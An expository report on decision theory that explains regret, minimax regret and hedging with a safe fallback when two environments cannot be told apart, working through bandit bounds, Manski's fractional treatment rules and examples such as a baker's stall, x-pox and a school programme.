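# Hedging between two environments that cannot yet be told apart: when to keep a safe fallback, and what it costs in regret

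## Environments, regret and what it means to tell two environments apart

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the chooser does not know. Hedging means accepting a smaller gain if a guess about those facts is right in order to lose less if it is wrong. It matters most when two descriptions of the world both fit the evidence, but the best action under one is bad under the other.

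A baker rents a stall in an unfamiliar market town. Some towns in the region buy rye bread, while others want sweet buns and won't buy rye. The baker's only evidence is the sales book of the previous stallholder, who brought plain rolls every market day and sold them. Plain rolls sell equally well in both kinds of town, so the baker has to decide what to bring without knowing which kind this is.

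### Earnings and regret

An *environment* is a complete rule for what the decision maker observes and earns after each action. The baker considers two of them possible, a rye town and a bun town. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, from everything the decision maker has observed so far. "Always bring rye" is a policy, and so is "bring rye on the first day and switch to buns if it does not sell". Suppose that a market day brings in these average takings, in dollars:

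| Earnings | Rye town | Bun town |
|---|---|---|
| Rye | 100 | 20 |
| Buns | 40 | 60 |

*Regret* is what the best policy for the true environment would have earned on average, minus what the policy in use earns on average. To get it, subtract each entry from the largest one in its column:

| Regret | Rye town | Bun town |
|---|---|---|
| Rye | 0 | 40 |
| Buns | 60 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the part of the result that no choice could have changed. Sixty dollars a day is poor for a rye town, but it is the most anyone can earn in a bun town, so the regret there is zero. A policy's *maximum regret* is its largest regret in any environment still considered possible. It is 40 dollars for rye and 60 for buns.

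Plain rolls bring in 55 dollars in either town. They are a *safe fallback*, a policy with acceptable earnings in every environment considered possible, though it may be best in none. What counts as acceptable depends on a threshold, such as the stall's rent. If the rent is 50 dollars a day, rolls are the only product that covers it in both towns. The regret from selling rolls is 45 dollars in a rye town and 5 in a bun town.

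Most of the theory concerns choices that repeat. In the standard model, the multi-armed bandit (after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit), the decision maker picks one of several options, called *arms*, in each round and sees only the result of the arm picked. The number of rounds, $T$, is the *horizon*. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes $\mu(a)$ for the mean earnings of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the best mean, and calls the difference $\mu^* - \mu(a)$ the *gap* of the arm. Regret over the whole horizon is then

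$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the arm picked in round $t$. It is the sum of the gaps of the arms picked, averaged over chance. A baker who brings rolls for 20 market days has a total regret of 900 dollars in a rye town and 100 in a bun town.

The formula assumes that a bad round doesn't change what can be earned in later rounds. In some environments, however, an action can lead to a *trap*, a situation in which good earnings are never possible again. If the market banned any baker who had a bad first day, bringing one load of rye to a bun town would cost the baker far more than 40 dollars.

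### Identical under one policy, different under another

Two environments are *indistinguishable* when they produce the same, or nearly the same, distribution of observations under the policies actually used, so a change of policy can make them distinguishable. A baker who sells only rolls will take in the same amount in a town that prefers rye as in one that prefers buns, and even twenty years of sales won't show which town it is. A day of selling rye brings in about 100 dollars in the first town and about 20 in the second, so one day is enough to tell them apart unless daily takings vary widely.

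A short trial can greatly reduce regret. Suppose the baker sells rye on the first day, then whichever speciality that day's sales support, and assume for simplicity that those sales always identify the town correctly. Over 20 days, this policy has zero regret in a rye town and 40 dollars in a bun town, compared with 900 and 100 dollars for selling rolls every day. The rolls, though a safe fallback, lead to more regret in both towns because selling them produces no evidence about which town it is. The baker cannot always rely on a trial, because there may be only one market day, there may be a trap, or each day's sales may provide little evidence.

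*Total variation distance* measures how well observations can distinguish two environments. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so 0 means identical and 1 means perfectly separable. For one flip of a fair coin and one flip of a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time, it is 0.05. If the total variation distance between everything a policy would observe in two environments is 0.05, the probability that the policy takes a given action differs by at most 0.05 between them. If the distance is 0, the policy must behave identically in both, so it incurs some regret in at least one of them whenever no single behaviour is best in both.

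*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the evidence that observations give, on average, for one distribution over another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

With the two coins, each head multiplies the odds in favour of "biased" by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each tail multiplies them by 0.9. The natural log of the odds therefore rises by 0.0953 with each head and falls by 0.1054 with each tail. If the coin is biased, the average change per flip is 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054, or about 0.005, which is the KL divergence of a single flip.

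KL divergence is useful here because it adds up over independent rounds, so a hundred flips give 0.5. Total variation distance can't add up in this way, since it never exceeds 1, but twice its square is at most the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). After a hundred flips the distance is therefore at most 0.5, and its actual value is about 0.38. The best test guesses "biased" on 53 heads or more, which happens about 69 percent of the time with the biased coin and 31 percent with the fair one. So nearly one guess in three is still wrong after a hundred flips, and the number of flips needed for a reliable answer grows with the inverse square of the bias.

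Now suppose the decision maker has two coins. Coin A is fair in both environments, while coin B is fair in one and lands heads 55 percent of the time in the other. Flips of A add nothing to the KL divergence, however many there are. A policy that flips B in one round out of ten therefore collects evidence at a tenth of the rate of a policy that flips B every round. Slivkins proves limits on what any bandit algorithm can achieve by using the fact that, when two environments differ in only one arm, the other arms add nothing to the divergence.

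### A draw, a split or a schedule

*Mixing* means giving positive weight to more than one policy. A baker who wants half rye and half rolls can mix by tossing a coin each morning to decide which to load into the van, by filling half the shelf with each, or by bringing rye one market day and rolls the next.

The coin toss, the split shelf and alternation all earn the same on average. In a bun town, the coin toss yields 20 or 55 dollars with equal chance, an average of 37.50. The split shelf yields 37.50 every day, assuming that takings scale with shelf space, and alternation averages 37.50 a day over any two days. Because regret is an average, it is 22.50 dollars a day for all three. They differ in how much the results vary and in when the evidence arrives. The split shelf shows on the first morning how rye sells, whereas the coin may land on rolls for a week.

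Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects a whole community and kills everyone who isn't treated effectively. There are two treatments. One works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency could pick one treatment by coin toss and give it to everyone, which would save everyone or no one, or it could give each treatment to half the population, which would save exactly half. Expected survival is 50 percent under both policies, but the difference in spread is hard to ignore when lives are at stake. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. He points out that an individual patient can't split treatments this way, since one person takes one treatment and lives or dies.

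### Choosing by probability, by the worst case or by regret

If there is only one market day, the baker has no chance to learn, and three decision rules each give a different answer for how much of each bread to bring.

Under the *Bayesian rule* the decision maker puts probabilities on the environments and maximises expected earnings. Under *maximin* the decision maker picks the policy whose worst-case earnings are highest. *Minimax regret* directs the decision maker to the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here are the figures, with even odds for the Bayesian column:

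| Policy | Expected earnings at even odds | Worst-case earnings | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rye | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| All buns | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| All rolls | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| Half rye, half rolls | 57.50 | 37.50 | 22.50 |

The Bayesian baker brings rye, the maximin baker brings rolls, and the minimax-regret baker brings half of each.

No other mixture has a maximum regret below 22.50. To see why, suppose the town is chosen at random, with a 7/16 probability of a rye town. Rye and rolls then each have an average regret of 22.50, and buns have 26.25. Any mixture of the three therefore averages at least 22.50, so its regret must be at least 22.50 in one or both towns.

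Each rule has a weakness. The Bayesian baker needs a probability that the town is a rye town, and the sales book does not give one. The best choice also changes abruptly as that probability rises, from buns below 1/4 to rolls between 1/4 and 7/16 and rye above 7/16. If a mix earns the weighted average of what its parts earn, mixing lowers expected earnings except at the exact thresholds, so the Bayesian baker has no reason to hedge by mixing.

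Maximin has the opposite fault, since it ignores the income lost by being cautious. If rye earned 150 dollars in a rye town instead of 100, the maximin baker would still bring only rolls, whereas minimax regret would raise the share of rye from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

Minimax regret depends on options that nobody takes. If buns are taken off the menu, the best available result in a bun town falls from 60 dollars to 55, and the recommended share of rye rises from 50 percent to about 56, even though the recommended mixture never contained a bun. Some decision theorists think this disqualifies minimax regret. It is at least a reason to be careful about which policies to include in the comparison.

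### Where the ideas came from

The problem of choosing between two treatments with little evidence goes back at least to Thompson (1933). *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* gave methods for judging small samples under different treatments, to help plan further research.

The statistician Abraham Wald supplied the general framework. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces it from a 1939 paper that treated a statistical problem as a choice of what to do, with a loss attached to each mistake. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells went on for thousands of rounds after a seasoned officer would have seen the answer, and Wald devised a test that could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. By 1945 Wald was describing statistical problems as a game against Nature, in which it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted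 to do harm. The theory covers both experiments of fixed size and experiments that proceed step by step, and *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) extended it to weaker assumptions. Wald also showed that under fairly general conditions a minimax solution is the Bayesian solution for some set of probabilities, as in the lottery with 7 chances in 16.

Leonard Savage introduced regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book on statistical decisions. According to Giocoli, Savage used the example of whether to carry an umbrella, and defined loss as the most that any act could have earned in the true state minus what the chosen act earned. Savage presented the resulting rule as Wald's own, but later writers separate the two men's rules. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, credit Wald with maximin and Savage with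 minimax regret, and trace the assumption of even odds to Laplace. Savage defended the rule only narrowly. He thought a single person always has some probabilities to work with, but a group whose members disagree about them may need a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

A year later, Robbins (1952) posed the repeated version in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, using two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. He measured the long-run loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", which is regret per round. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it loses up to 50 cents a toss, and so does alternating between the two forever. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails loses at most about 17 cents. The loss per toss falls to zero in the long run, whatever the biases, if the player tosses each coin on a sparse, fixed schedule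 of rounds and in all other rounds tosses the one with the better average so far.

Alternating is a terrible hedge in this problem because it continues even after there is enough evidence to tell the environments apart. Justifying a hedge therefore requires specifying when that evidence will not arrive, will arrive too late, or can be gathered only with too much loss. This report tests, case by case, the principle that a decision maker should mix policies or keep some weight on a safe fallback when two environments both fit the evidence, the policies that are safe to use cannot tell them apart, and the best policy for each does badly in the other. The principle also holds that the resulting regret is worth accepting.

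## One choice between two possible worlds on identical evidence

The smallest useful example has two environments, two actions and a single choice. Yu (2026) constructs one in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* to find the limits of learning from recorded demonstrations. The first action always earns 1/2. The second earns 1 in the favourable environment and 0 in the unfavourable one. The demonstrator always took the first action, so the recordings are the same in both environments, no matter how many are collected.

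A learner who has only the recordings must behave identically in both environments. Let $p$ be the probability that it takes the uncertain action. In the favourable environment, the learner loses 1/2 whenever it takes the safe action, so its average regret is $(1-p)/2$. In the unfavourable environment, it loses 1/2 whenever it takes the uncertain action, so its average regret is $p/2$. These regrets add up to 1/2 for any $p$, so the larger is at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when $p = 1/2$.

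Copying the demonstrator ($p = 0$) is the safe fallback. It is the maximin choice because it guarantees 1/2, while every other $p$ yields less on average in the unfavourable environment. But its maximum regret is 1/2, twice that of a coin toss. Trying the uncertain action once before the choice that counts would reveal the environment and reduce the regret to zero, which further watching cannot do.

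Recordings that include both actions may not distinguish the environments either. In another of Yu's constructions, the demonstrator takes each action half the time, following a private signal that the recordings omit. The outcome depends on the action in one environment and only on the signal in the other. Since the action always matches the signal, the recordings are again identical. But if only a good outcome counts, there is no need to hedge, because action 1 is better in the first environment and no worse in the second. Identical evidence is a reason to hedge only when the best action also differs between the environments.

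### A floor for every policy

Most evidence favours one environment at least slightly. The figure of 1/4 is a special case of a bound that covers partial evidence too. Suppose that, for every available action, the regrets in the two environments add up to at least $D$. With two actions, each right in one environment and equally costly in the other, $D$ is simply the cost of a wrong choice. Write $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$ for the probabilities of seeing data $x$ in the two environments, and $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(x)$ for the average regret, in each environment, of whatever the policy does on seeing $x$. Then

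$$\text{maximum regret} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \sum_x \big[P_1(x)\,r_1(x) + P_2(x)\,r_2(x)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \sum_x \min\{P_1(x),P_2(x)\}\,\big[r_1(x)+r_2(x)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{D}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

The first step holds because the larger of two numbers is at least their average. The second replaces each probability with the smaller of the pair, which cannot raise the sum. The last step holds because the bracket is at least $D$ and the smaller probabilities add up to one minus the total variation distance, TV. This is because TV is the total excess of one distribution over the other, summed over the outcomes to which the first gives more probability.

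Statisticians know this as Le Cam's two-point bound. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) states it for any kind of loss, and *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) recovers it as the simplest case in a wider family of bounds, where each side is one distribution rather than a set. In Yu's example, $D$ is 1/2 and TV is 0, which gives 1/4. For the fair and biased coins of the previous section, TV after a hundred flips is about 0.38. If acting on the wrong guess costs a dollar, every policy has a maximum regret of at least 31 cents. The best test achieves this bound because it errs about 31 percent of the time with either coin.

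The size of the loss from a mistake matters as much as how well the data separate the environments. *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (2020) applies the same steps to a bidder who values an item at 1 and pays their bid if they win. The highest rival bid is either 1/3 or 2/3. If the chance of the low rival bid is 55 percent in one environment and 45 percent in the other, bidding 1/3 earns an average of 0.367 or 0.300, while bidding 2/3 earns 0.333 in both. One past auction provides very little evidence about which environment the bidder is in (TV is 0.1), but a wrong bid loses only 0.033 on average, so the floor is only 0.015. When environments are hard to tell apart, choosing wrongly between them often loses little, so hedging matters when the evidence is weak and a mistake would still cause a large loss.

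The best policy's regret may be higher than this lower bound. For the baker, regret summed over the two environments is 40 dollars for rye, 60 for buns and 50 for rolls, so $D$ is 40 and the bound is 20 dollars, but the true minimum is 22.50. The bound is lower because the first step of its proof weights the two environments equally. The earlier proof gave a rye town a 7/16 chance, and those weights yield the true minimum.

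### No safe action

Manski's X-pox example is the same problem with no fallback and no time for a trial. The disease has two treatments, only one of which works, and everyone given the wrong one dies. Because the evidence is identical in both environments, every allocation has a maximum regret of at least half the population. Giving each treatment to half the population achieves that minimum.

Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, adds probabilities to the example. Experts agree that treatment A works with probability 0.3 and treatment B with probability 0.7. If the planner values each extra survivor equally, the Bayesian choice is B for everyone. Expected survival is then 70 percent, with a 30 percent chance that humanity dies out. If welfare is instead the logarithm of the survival rate, the best policy gives B to 70 percent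 of people and A to the rest. Expected survival falls to 58 percent, but at least 30 percent are certain to survive. Individuals choosing for themselves would all take B, so only a planner can divide the treatments this way.

The calculation changes considerably if infection comes in two waves, as Manski supposes in the later version. Splitting the first wave evenly between the two treatments saves half of it and reveals which treatment works, so everyone in the second wave can get that treatment and survive.

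An even split is ethically troubling because half the patients die after receiving the wrong treatment, though they did not differ in any observable way from those who received the right one. Manski replies that everyone had the same chance beforehand, and that societies already accept this kind of equality in jury service, random tax audits and draft lotteries. People may not accept it for a lethal disease. Giving everyone the same treatment would at least ensure that they all had the same outcome.

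### Two gambles and a fallback

Now add a safe fallback. Gamble 1 earns 1 in environment 1 and loses $L$ in environment 2. Gamble 2 does the reverse. The fallback earns $s$, which is less than 1, in both. The best anyone can earn is 1 in either environment, so the regrets are:

| Regret | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | $1+L$ |
| Gamble 2 | $1+L$ | 0 |
| Fallback | $1-s$ | $1-s$ |

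The regrets of each gamble add up to $1+L$, and those of the fallback to $2(1-s)$. With identical evidence, the two-point bound says that no policy has a maximum regret below the smaller of $(1+L)/2$ and $1-s$. An even split between the gambles has a regret of $(1+L)/2$ in both environments, and the fallback alone has $1-s$. Whichever is smaller is therefore the best any policy can do. The fallback wins when

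$$s > \frac{1-L}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is what choosing between the gambles with a fair coin earns on average in either environment. So the decision maker only has to compare that average with what the fallback earns.

When $L = 3$ and $s = 0$, an even split loses 1 on average and has a regret of 2, while the fallback earns nothing and has a regret of 1, so all the weight should go on the fallback. When $L = 0$ and $s = 0.2$, a wrong gamble neither earns nor loses anything. The even split then earns 0.5 on average and has a regret of 0.5, while the fallback earns 0.2 and has a regret of 0.8. A decision maker who chooses the fallback for safety in this case gives up more than half of the attainable average. X-pox follows this second pattern, with $L = 0$ and a fallback that earns nothing.

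In this symmetric problem, mixing the fallback with the gambles is never strictly best. Regret changes linearly as weight moves from the gambles to the fallback, so it is lowest with either all the weight on the fallback or none, except when $s = (1-L)/2$ and every such mix ties. Manski found the same tie by starting with two treatments, each better in some environment. He proved, under a mild continuity condition, that minimax regret always requires giving each treatment to some people. He then added a third treatment whose average outcome matched that of the best split in every environment. Giving everyone the third treatment was just as good as that split, so the two-treatment result does not extend to three.

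Maximin, applied to average earnings, gives the same answers as minimax regret in this special case, because the best attainable result is the same in both environments. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases.

### A lopsided fallback

The all-or-nothing answer depends on the fallback being equally regrettable in both environments. Few real fallbacks are. Suppose the regrets are:

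| Regret | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gamble 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Fallback | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The fallback alone has a maximum regret of 0.6, in environment 2. Gamble 2 has no regret there, so putting a little weight on it lowers the maximum. With weight $w$ on the fallback and $1-w$ on Gamble 2, the regret is $0.2w + 3(1-w)$ in environment 1 and $0.6w$ in environment 2. These are equal at $w = 3/3.4$, or about 88 percent, where the maximum regret is about 0.53. No mixture does better. If environment 1 has a probability of 3/17, the average regret is about 0.53 for the fallback and for Gamble 2, and 2.47 for Gamble 1. Every mixture therefore averages at least about 0.53, so its regret is at least that high in one of the environments.

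The same reasoning applies to any fallback whose regret is larger in one environment than in the other. Putting a small enough weight on the action that is best in the environment where the fallback does worse always lowers the maximum regret. Relying on the fallback alone is therefore optimal under minimax regret only when its regrets in the two environments are equal. The baker mixes rye and rolls evenly for the same reason, since rolls have a far larger regret in a rye town than in a bun town.

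The value of the extra weight is less clear. When a mistake would cause very large regret, the fallback alone is nearly optimal. If Gamble 2 had a regret of 30 in environment 1 instead of 3, its share would shrink from 12 percent to about 1.3 percent, and the maximum regret would be 0.59, compared with 0.6 for the fallback alone. Even in the original example, the decision maker accepts a 12 percent chance of a regret of 3 in environment 1 to lower the average regret in environment 2 by 0.07. Most people would probably take the fallback instead.

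### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians think that all this tossing of coins is a mistake. Give environment 1 a probability $q$, and let $u_1(a)$ and $u_2(a)$ be the earnings of action $a$ in the two environments. A policy that takes action $a$ with probability $w_a$ has expected earnings of

$$\sum_a w_a\,\big[q\,u_1(a) + (1-q)\,u_2(a)\big] \;\le\; \max_a \big[q\,u_1(a) + (1-q)\,u_2(a)\big].$$

A mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For every value of $q$, some unmixed action therefore does at least as well as any mixture, and strictly better unless all the actions in the mixture tie. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) asks why anyone would mix a worse option with a better one.

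The argument does not depend on getting $q$ right. Suppose the Bayesian adopts the least favourable probability, 3/17, which the proof above used to show that a mixture was optimal. The fallback and Gamble 2 then tie, so the Bayesian can take the fallback without randomizing. In the example with $L = 0$ and $s = 0.2$, the better gamble earns more than the coin's 0.5 at every probability except one half, where it earns the same. Preferring the coin would also be odd, because tossing it means choosing to know less about one's own action than one could, and a Bayesian never gives anything up to avoid free information.

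The objection does not rule out splitting a population. With logarithmic welfare, the Bayesian planner in the x-pox story splits the population 70 to 30, because welfare depends on how many people survive in each environment and a split changes that number. Under a lottery that gives everyone A or everyone B, either everyone lives or everyone dies, so the linearity argument still applies. Manski notes in a footnote that assigning fixed fractions of a population to treatments is not a mixed strategy in the decision theorist's sense, because a mixed strategy would make the fractions themselves random.

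### The reply from the worst case

The objection follows once $q$ has a value, but identical evidence cannot supply one. Each recording in Yu's example is equally likely in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged, however many recordings are made. A Bayesian who starts at 51 percent for the favourable environment takes the uncertain action, and one who starts at 49 percent takes the safe one. The maximum regret is 1/2 either way, and the choice depends entirely on the starting guess. The objection therefore holds only if the decision maker can defend that guess.

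The linearity argument also does not apply to someone who judges policies by their worst environment. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) states that randomising cannot help exactly when the value of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the values of its parts. Expected earnings meet that condition, but maximum regret does not. Each gamble with $L = 0$ has a maximum regret of 1, while an even mixture of the two has a maximum regret of 0.5, because the gambles fail in different environments.

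Bayesians can still ask why the worst environment deserves so much attention. The reason is clear in a game against an opponent, who will beat a predictable player of rock-paper-scissors but cannot exploit a uniformly random one. Zollman grants that mixed strategies have this safety property in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but notes that safety as such carries no weight in traditional decision theory. An unknown town or disease isn't trying to outguess anyone. Treating it as an opponent avoids having to guess what it is like, but can lead to much worse decisions when there are decent grounds for guessing.

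Even a committed Bayesian should randomise in some cases that involve forgetting. Zollman describes a driver who must turn right after the second of two identical barns but can't remember whether one has already gone by. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early 0 and never turning 1. Always turning therefore earns 0 and never turning earns 1, but turning at each barn with probability 1/4 earns 9/8 on average, because only a driver who randomises can pass the first barn and turn at the second. In Icard's statistical parallel, an agent with only two memory states watches a coin that lands heads either 99 or 90 percent of the time and must guess which. The best deterministic rule is right about 57 percent of the time after 200 flips and hardly better than chance after 500, while a rule with a small random element stays at 77 percent or more. These results are solid, but they give no reason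 to randomise to a decision maker who chooses once with all the data at hand.

### After the coin has landed

Suppose the decision maker applies the worst-case standard to the example with $L = 0$ and $s = 0.2$ and tosses the coin, which selects Gamble 1. At this point Gamble 1 has a maximum regret of 1, the fallback has 0.8, and another toss has 0.5, so by the same standard the decision maker should ignore the result and toss again. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) describes the same problem for someone betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition. Letting a coin pick the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever ball comes out, but a bettor who dislikes unknown odds and cannot commit to the result will want to toss again after every toss.

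Zollman thinks this problem arises in general when someone strictly prefers a mixture. In his example, a traveller thinks the chance of a delay is between 20 and 70 percent and judges each itinerary by its lowest expected value in that range. For some preferences, her best option is to have a friend toss a coin and book accordingly. Hearing the result then leaves her worse off by her own standard, so she would rather not have heard it. A Bayesian never has this problem, because a Bayesian only tosses a coin between options with equal expected value.

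One remedy is to commit in advance, such as by letting someone else carry out the draw. Another is to model the problem so that the draw comes last. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) distinguishes randomising before the unknown state is settled from randomising afterwards, and notes that theorists have linked a dislike of unknown odds to a preference for the later draw. If the environment is settled before the coin is tossed, the decision maker has an even chance in each environment. If the coin is tossed first, the decision maker is left with a bet on an unknown environment. For a disease or a town whose nature is already fixed but hidden, the decision maker cannot observe any difference between these two descriptions, so it is hard to see why the choice should depend on which one is used.

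A random draw improves only the average regret. In Yu's example, flipping a coin lowers the average to 1/4 in either environment, but the actual regret is still 0 or 1/2, and 1/2 is also the worst possible regret without a coin. If the choice can be split evenly, the regret is 1/4 in both environments, and there is no unlucky draw to regret afterwards. For a single indivisible choice with no opponent, the case for drawing lots is weak. It rests on valuing a fair chance before the draw, which rationality doesn't seem to require.

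Formal results on minimax regret do not account for this difference. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, study a planner who has an estimate of a policy's effect with standard error $\sigma$, where the true effect may differ from the quantity the study measures by up to $k$. If $k$ is at most about $1.25\,\sigma$, the planner should follow the sign of the estimate, as if $k$ were zero. Above that threshold, some randomising is unavoidable. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) adds that infinitely many rules are then optimal, and that every optimal rule within a large regular class randomises. A more general result by Kohei Yata, which *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) summarises, is similar in that the planner follows the data where they are informative and chooses each option with probability one half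 where they are not.

Qiu and Stoye apply their rule to a college subsidy in Colombia and ask whether to raise the minimum test score. The data show the subsidy's effect only for students at the existing cut-off, so the effect on students further above it is partly guesswork. One case they consider is a 38-point increase under the loosest of three assumptions about how fast the effect can change with the score. The estimated loss from that increase is about 6,359 dollars per affected student, but the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 18,596 dollars to a gain of 5,878. Under the rule, the minimum is raised with probability 0.24. In five of the nine combinations of increase and assumption they tried, that probability is zero.

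If we take the estimate at face value, applying the new bar to 24 percent of the affected students limits the regret to about 4,470 dollars per student in either direction, compared with 5,878 for leaving the bar unchanged. A single random draw for the whole country with the same odds has the same average regret, but it has a 24 percent chance of exposing every affected student to a possible loss of 18,596 dollars. The theorem allows both approaches. Qiu and Stoye call the prescription to randomise "maybe controversial" and refer readers to Manski for a defence, but Manski defends splitting the students between the two policies.

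## A known treatment against a new one

Planners often know from experience how well an existing treatment works but very little about its proposed replacement. The existing treatment is then a safe fallback, and they must decide how many people to leave on it.

Let $W$ be the average welfare per person under the existing treatment. For the new one, the planner knows only that average welfare lies between $L$ and $U$, with $L < W < U$, so the new treatment may be better or worse. The planner gives it to a fraction $f$ of the population, chosen at random. If it is better, each person left on the old treatment loses up to $U-W$, so regret is at most $(1-f)(U-W)$. If it is worse, each person who received it loses up to $W-L$, and regret is at most $f(W-L)$. Raising $f$ lowers one of these limits and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

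$$(1-f)(U-W) = f(W-L) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = \frac{U-W}{U-L}.$$

This is Manski's formula, in which the share on the new treatment is its largest possible gain over the old one, $U-W$, divided by the whole range of uncertainty, $U-L$. Maximum regret is then $(U-W)(W-L)/(U-L)$, which is less than both the $U-W$ from keeping everyone on the old treatment and the $W-L$ from moving everyone to the new one. The old treatment is the extreme case of a lopsided fallback, because using it causes no regret in environments where the new treatment is worse.

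A Bayesian planner with linear welfare gives everyone the treatment with the higher expected result. A Bayesian planner with a concave welfare function, such as the logarithm in the x-pox case, may split the population, but Manski proves that even this planner gives the new treatment to nobody unless its expected result exceeds $W$. A minimax-regret planner gives the new treatment to some people whenever it could be better.

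### A school programme, year by year

Manski illustrates the formula with a school district that could add a summer preparatory programme before high school. The outcome is the number of grades a student completes in the following four years, which averages 2.7 under the existing curriculum. The district knows nothing about the programme's effect, so the average with it could be anything from 0 to 4. The formula gives the share of students to assign to the programme as (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 percent.

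A year later, 90 percent of the first participants have completed a grade. Their four-year average must be at least 0.9, and it can be at most 3.9 because three years remain. The share for the next cohort is therefore (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 40 percent. In the following three years, 80, 70 and 70 percent of the first participants complete a grade, which makes the true average 3.1. The formula gives these shares, and the regrets follow from them:

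| Cohort | Bounds on the new programme | Share receiving it | Maximum regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3.1 exactly | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on the fallback falls from 67.5 percent to zero as the bounds tighten around a good result, and rises if the result is bad. If only 60, 50 and 40 percent of participants had completed a grade in the first three years, the share on the programme would have fallen from 32.5 percent to 30, then 20, then zero.

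Manski calls this procedure the *adaptive minimax-regret* rule. Each year the planner applies the same formula to that year's bounds, without looking ahead. No cohort has to accept a worse allocation to benefit later ones, and the allocations produce evidence as a by-product.

However, the district needs to treat far fewer than a third of the students to learn which option is better. If a large district gave the programme to only 5 percent of each cohort until the bounds showed which option was better, it would get nearly the same evidence. Treating the rest of the 32.5 percent is a hedge against withholding a good programme. With the good result in the table, regret per student, summed over the cohorts, would be 1.52 grades under the 5 percent rule, compared with 0.83 under the adaptive rule. With the bad result, and 40 percent completing a grade in the fourth year too, it would be 0.12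 grades instead of 0.66.

Ordinary clinical trials are closer to the 5 percent policy. A typical trial for drug approval in the United States gives the new drug to two or three thousand people, though millions might need it. The standard treatment then stays in use unless a statistical test finds strong enough evidence for the drug. Manski objects that the usual error rates, 5 percent for adopting a useless treatment and 10 to 20 percent for rejecting a useful one, have no basis in patients' welfare. They also don't account for how much worse off each mistake leaves patients.

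The formula has its own weakness because it depends entirely on the two extremes. Nobody can complete more than four grades in four years, so $U$ is a certain upper bound here, but many outcomes have no such limit. If $L$ were 0 and $W$ 2.7, raising $U$ from 4 to 10 would raise the share on the new treatment from 32.5 to 73 percent, even if nobody thought 10 was likely. The share also depends on how the planner values the average outcome. With a logarithmic welfare function, the first cohort's share falls from 32.5 to about 24.5 percent.

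Parents may object that a lottery treats equal children unequally. The reply in the x-pox case was that everyone has the same chance beforehand. For schools, Manski adds that medical ethics already permits randomised trials when the evidence does not show which treatment is better, which is the only condition under which the formula splits a population. The comparison is imperfect, because trials usually recruit volunteers and the district's lottery would cover every student. Manski also makes a political argument for splitting, that groups that favour different treatments can compromise on the fractions. He shares Savage's view that minimax regret suits groups whose members disagree about probabilities.

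### What a larger sample cannot settle

A district with a million students would start with the same bounds, because the outcomes that matter have not happened yet. Econometricians distinguish this problem from *sampling noise*, the error from observing a limited number of cases, which shrinks as the sample grows. A quantity is *partially identified* when even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range.

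Manski gives an example from the Perry Preschool Project, a small randomised experiment. Of the children who received preschool, 67 percent later graduated from high school, compared with 49 percent of the others. Suppose a government offers preschool and lets families decide. Without assumptions about how families choose, the experiment shows only that the graduation rate would be between 16 and 100 percent, a much wider range than 49 to 67. The two rates add up to 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of children must graduate with or without preschool. If every other child graduates under just one of the two conditions, the rate would be 16 percent when all their families choose wrongly and 100 percent when all choose rightly. Repeating the experiment with a million children would measure the two rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. By the formula, a government deciding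 whether to offer preschool would offer it to (100 − 49)/(100 − 16), or 61 percent, of families.

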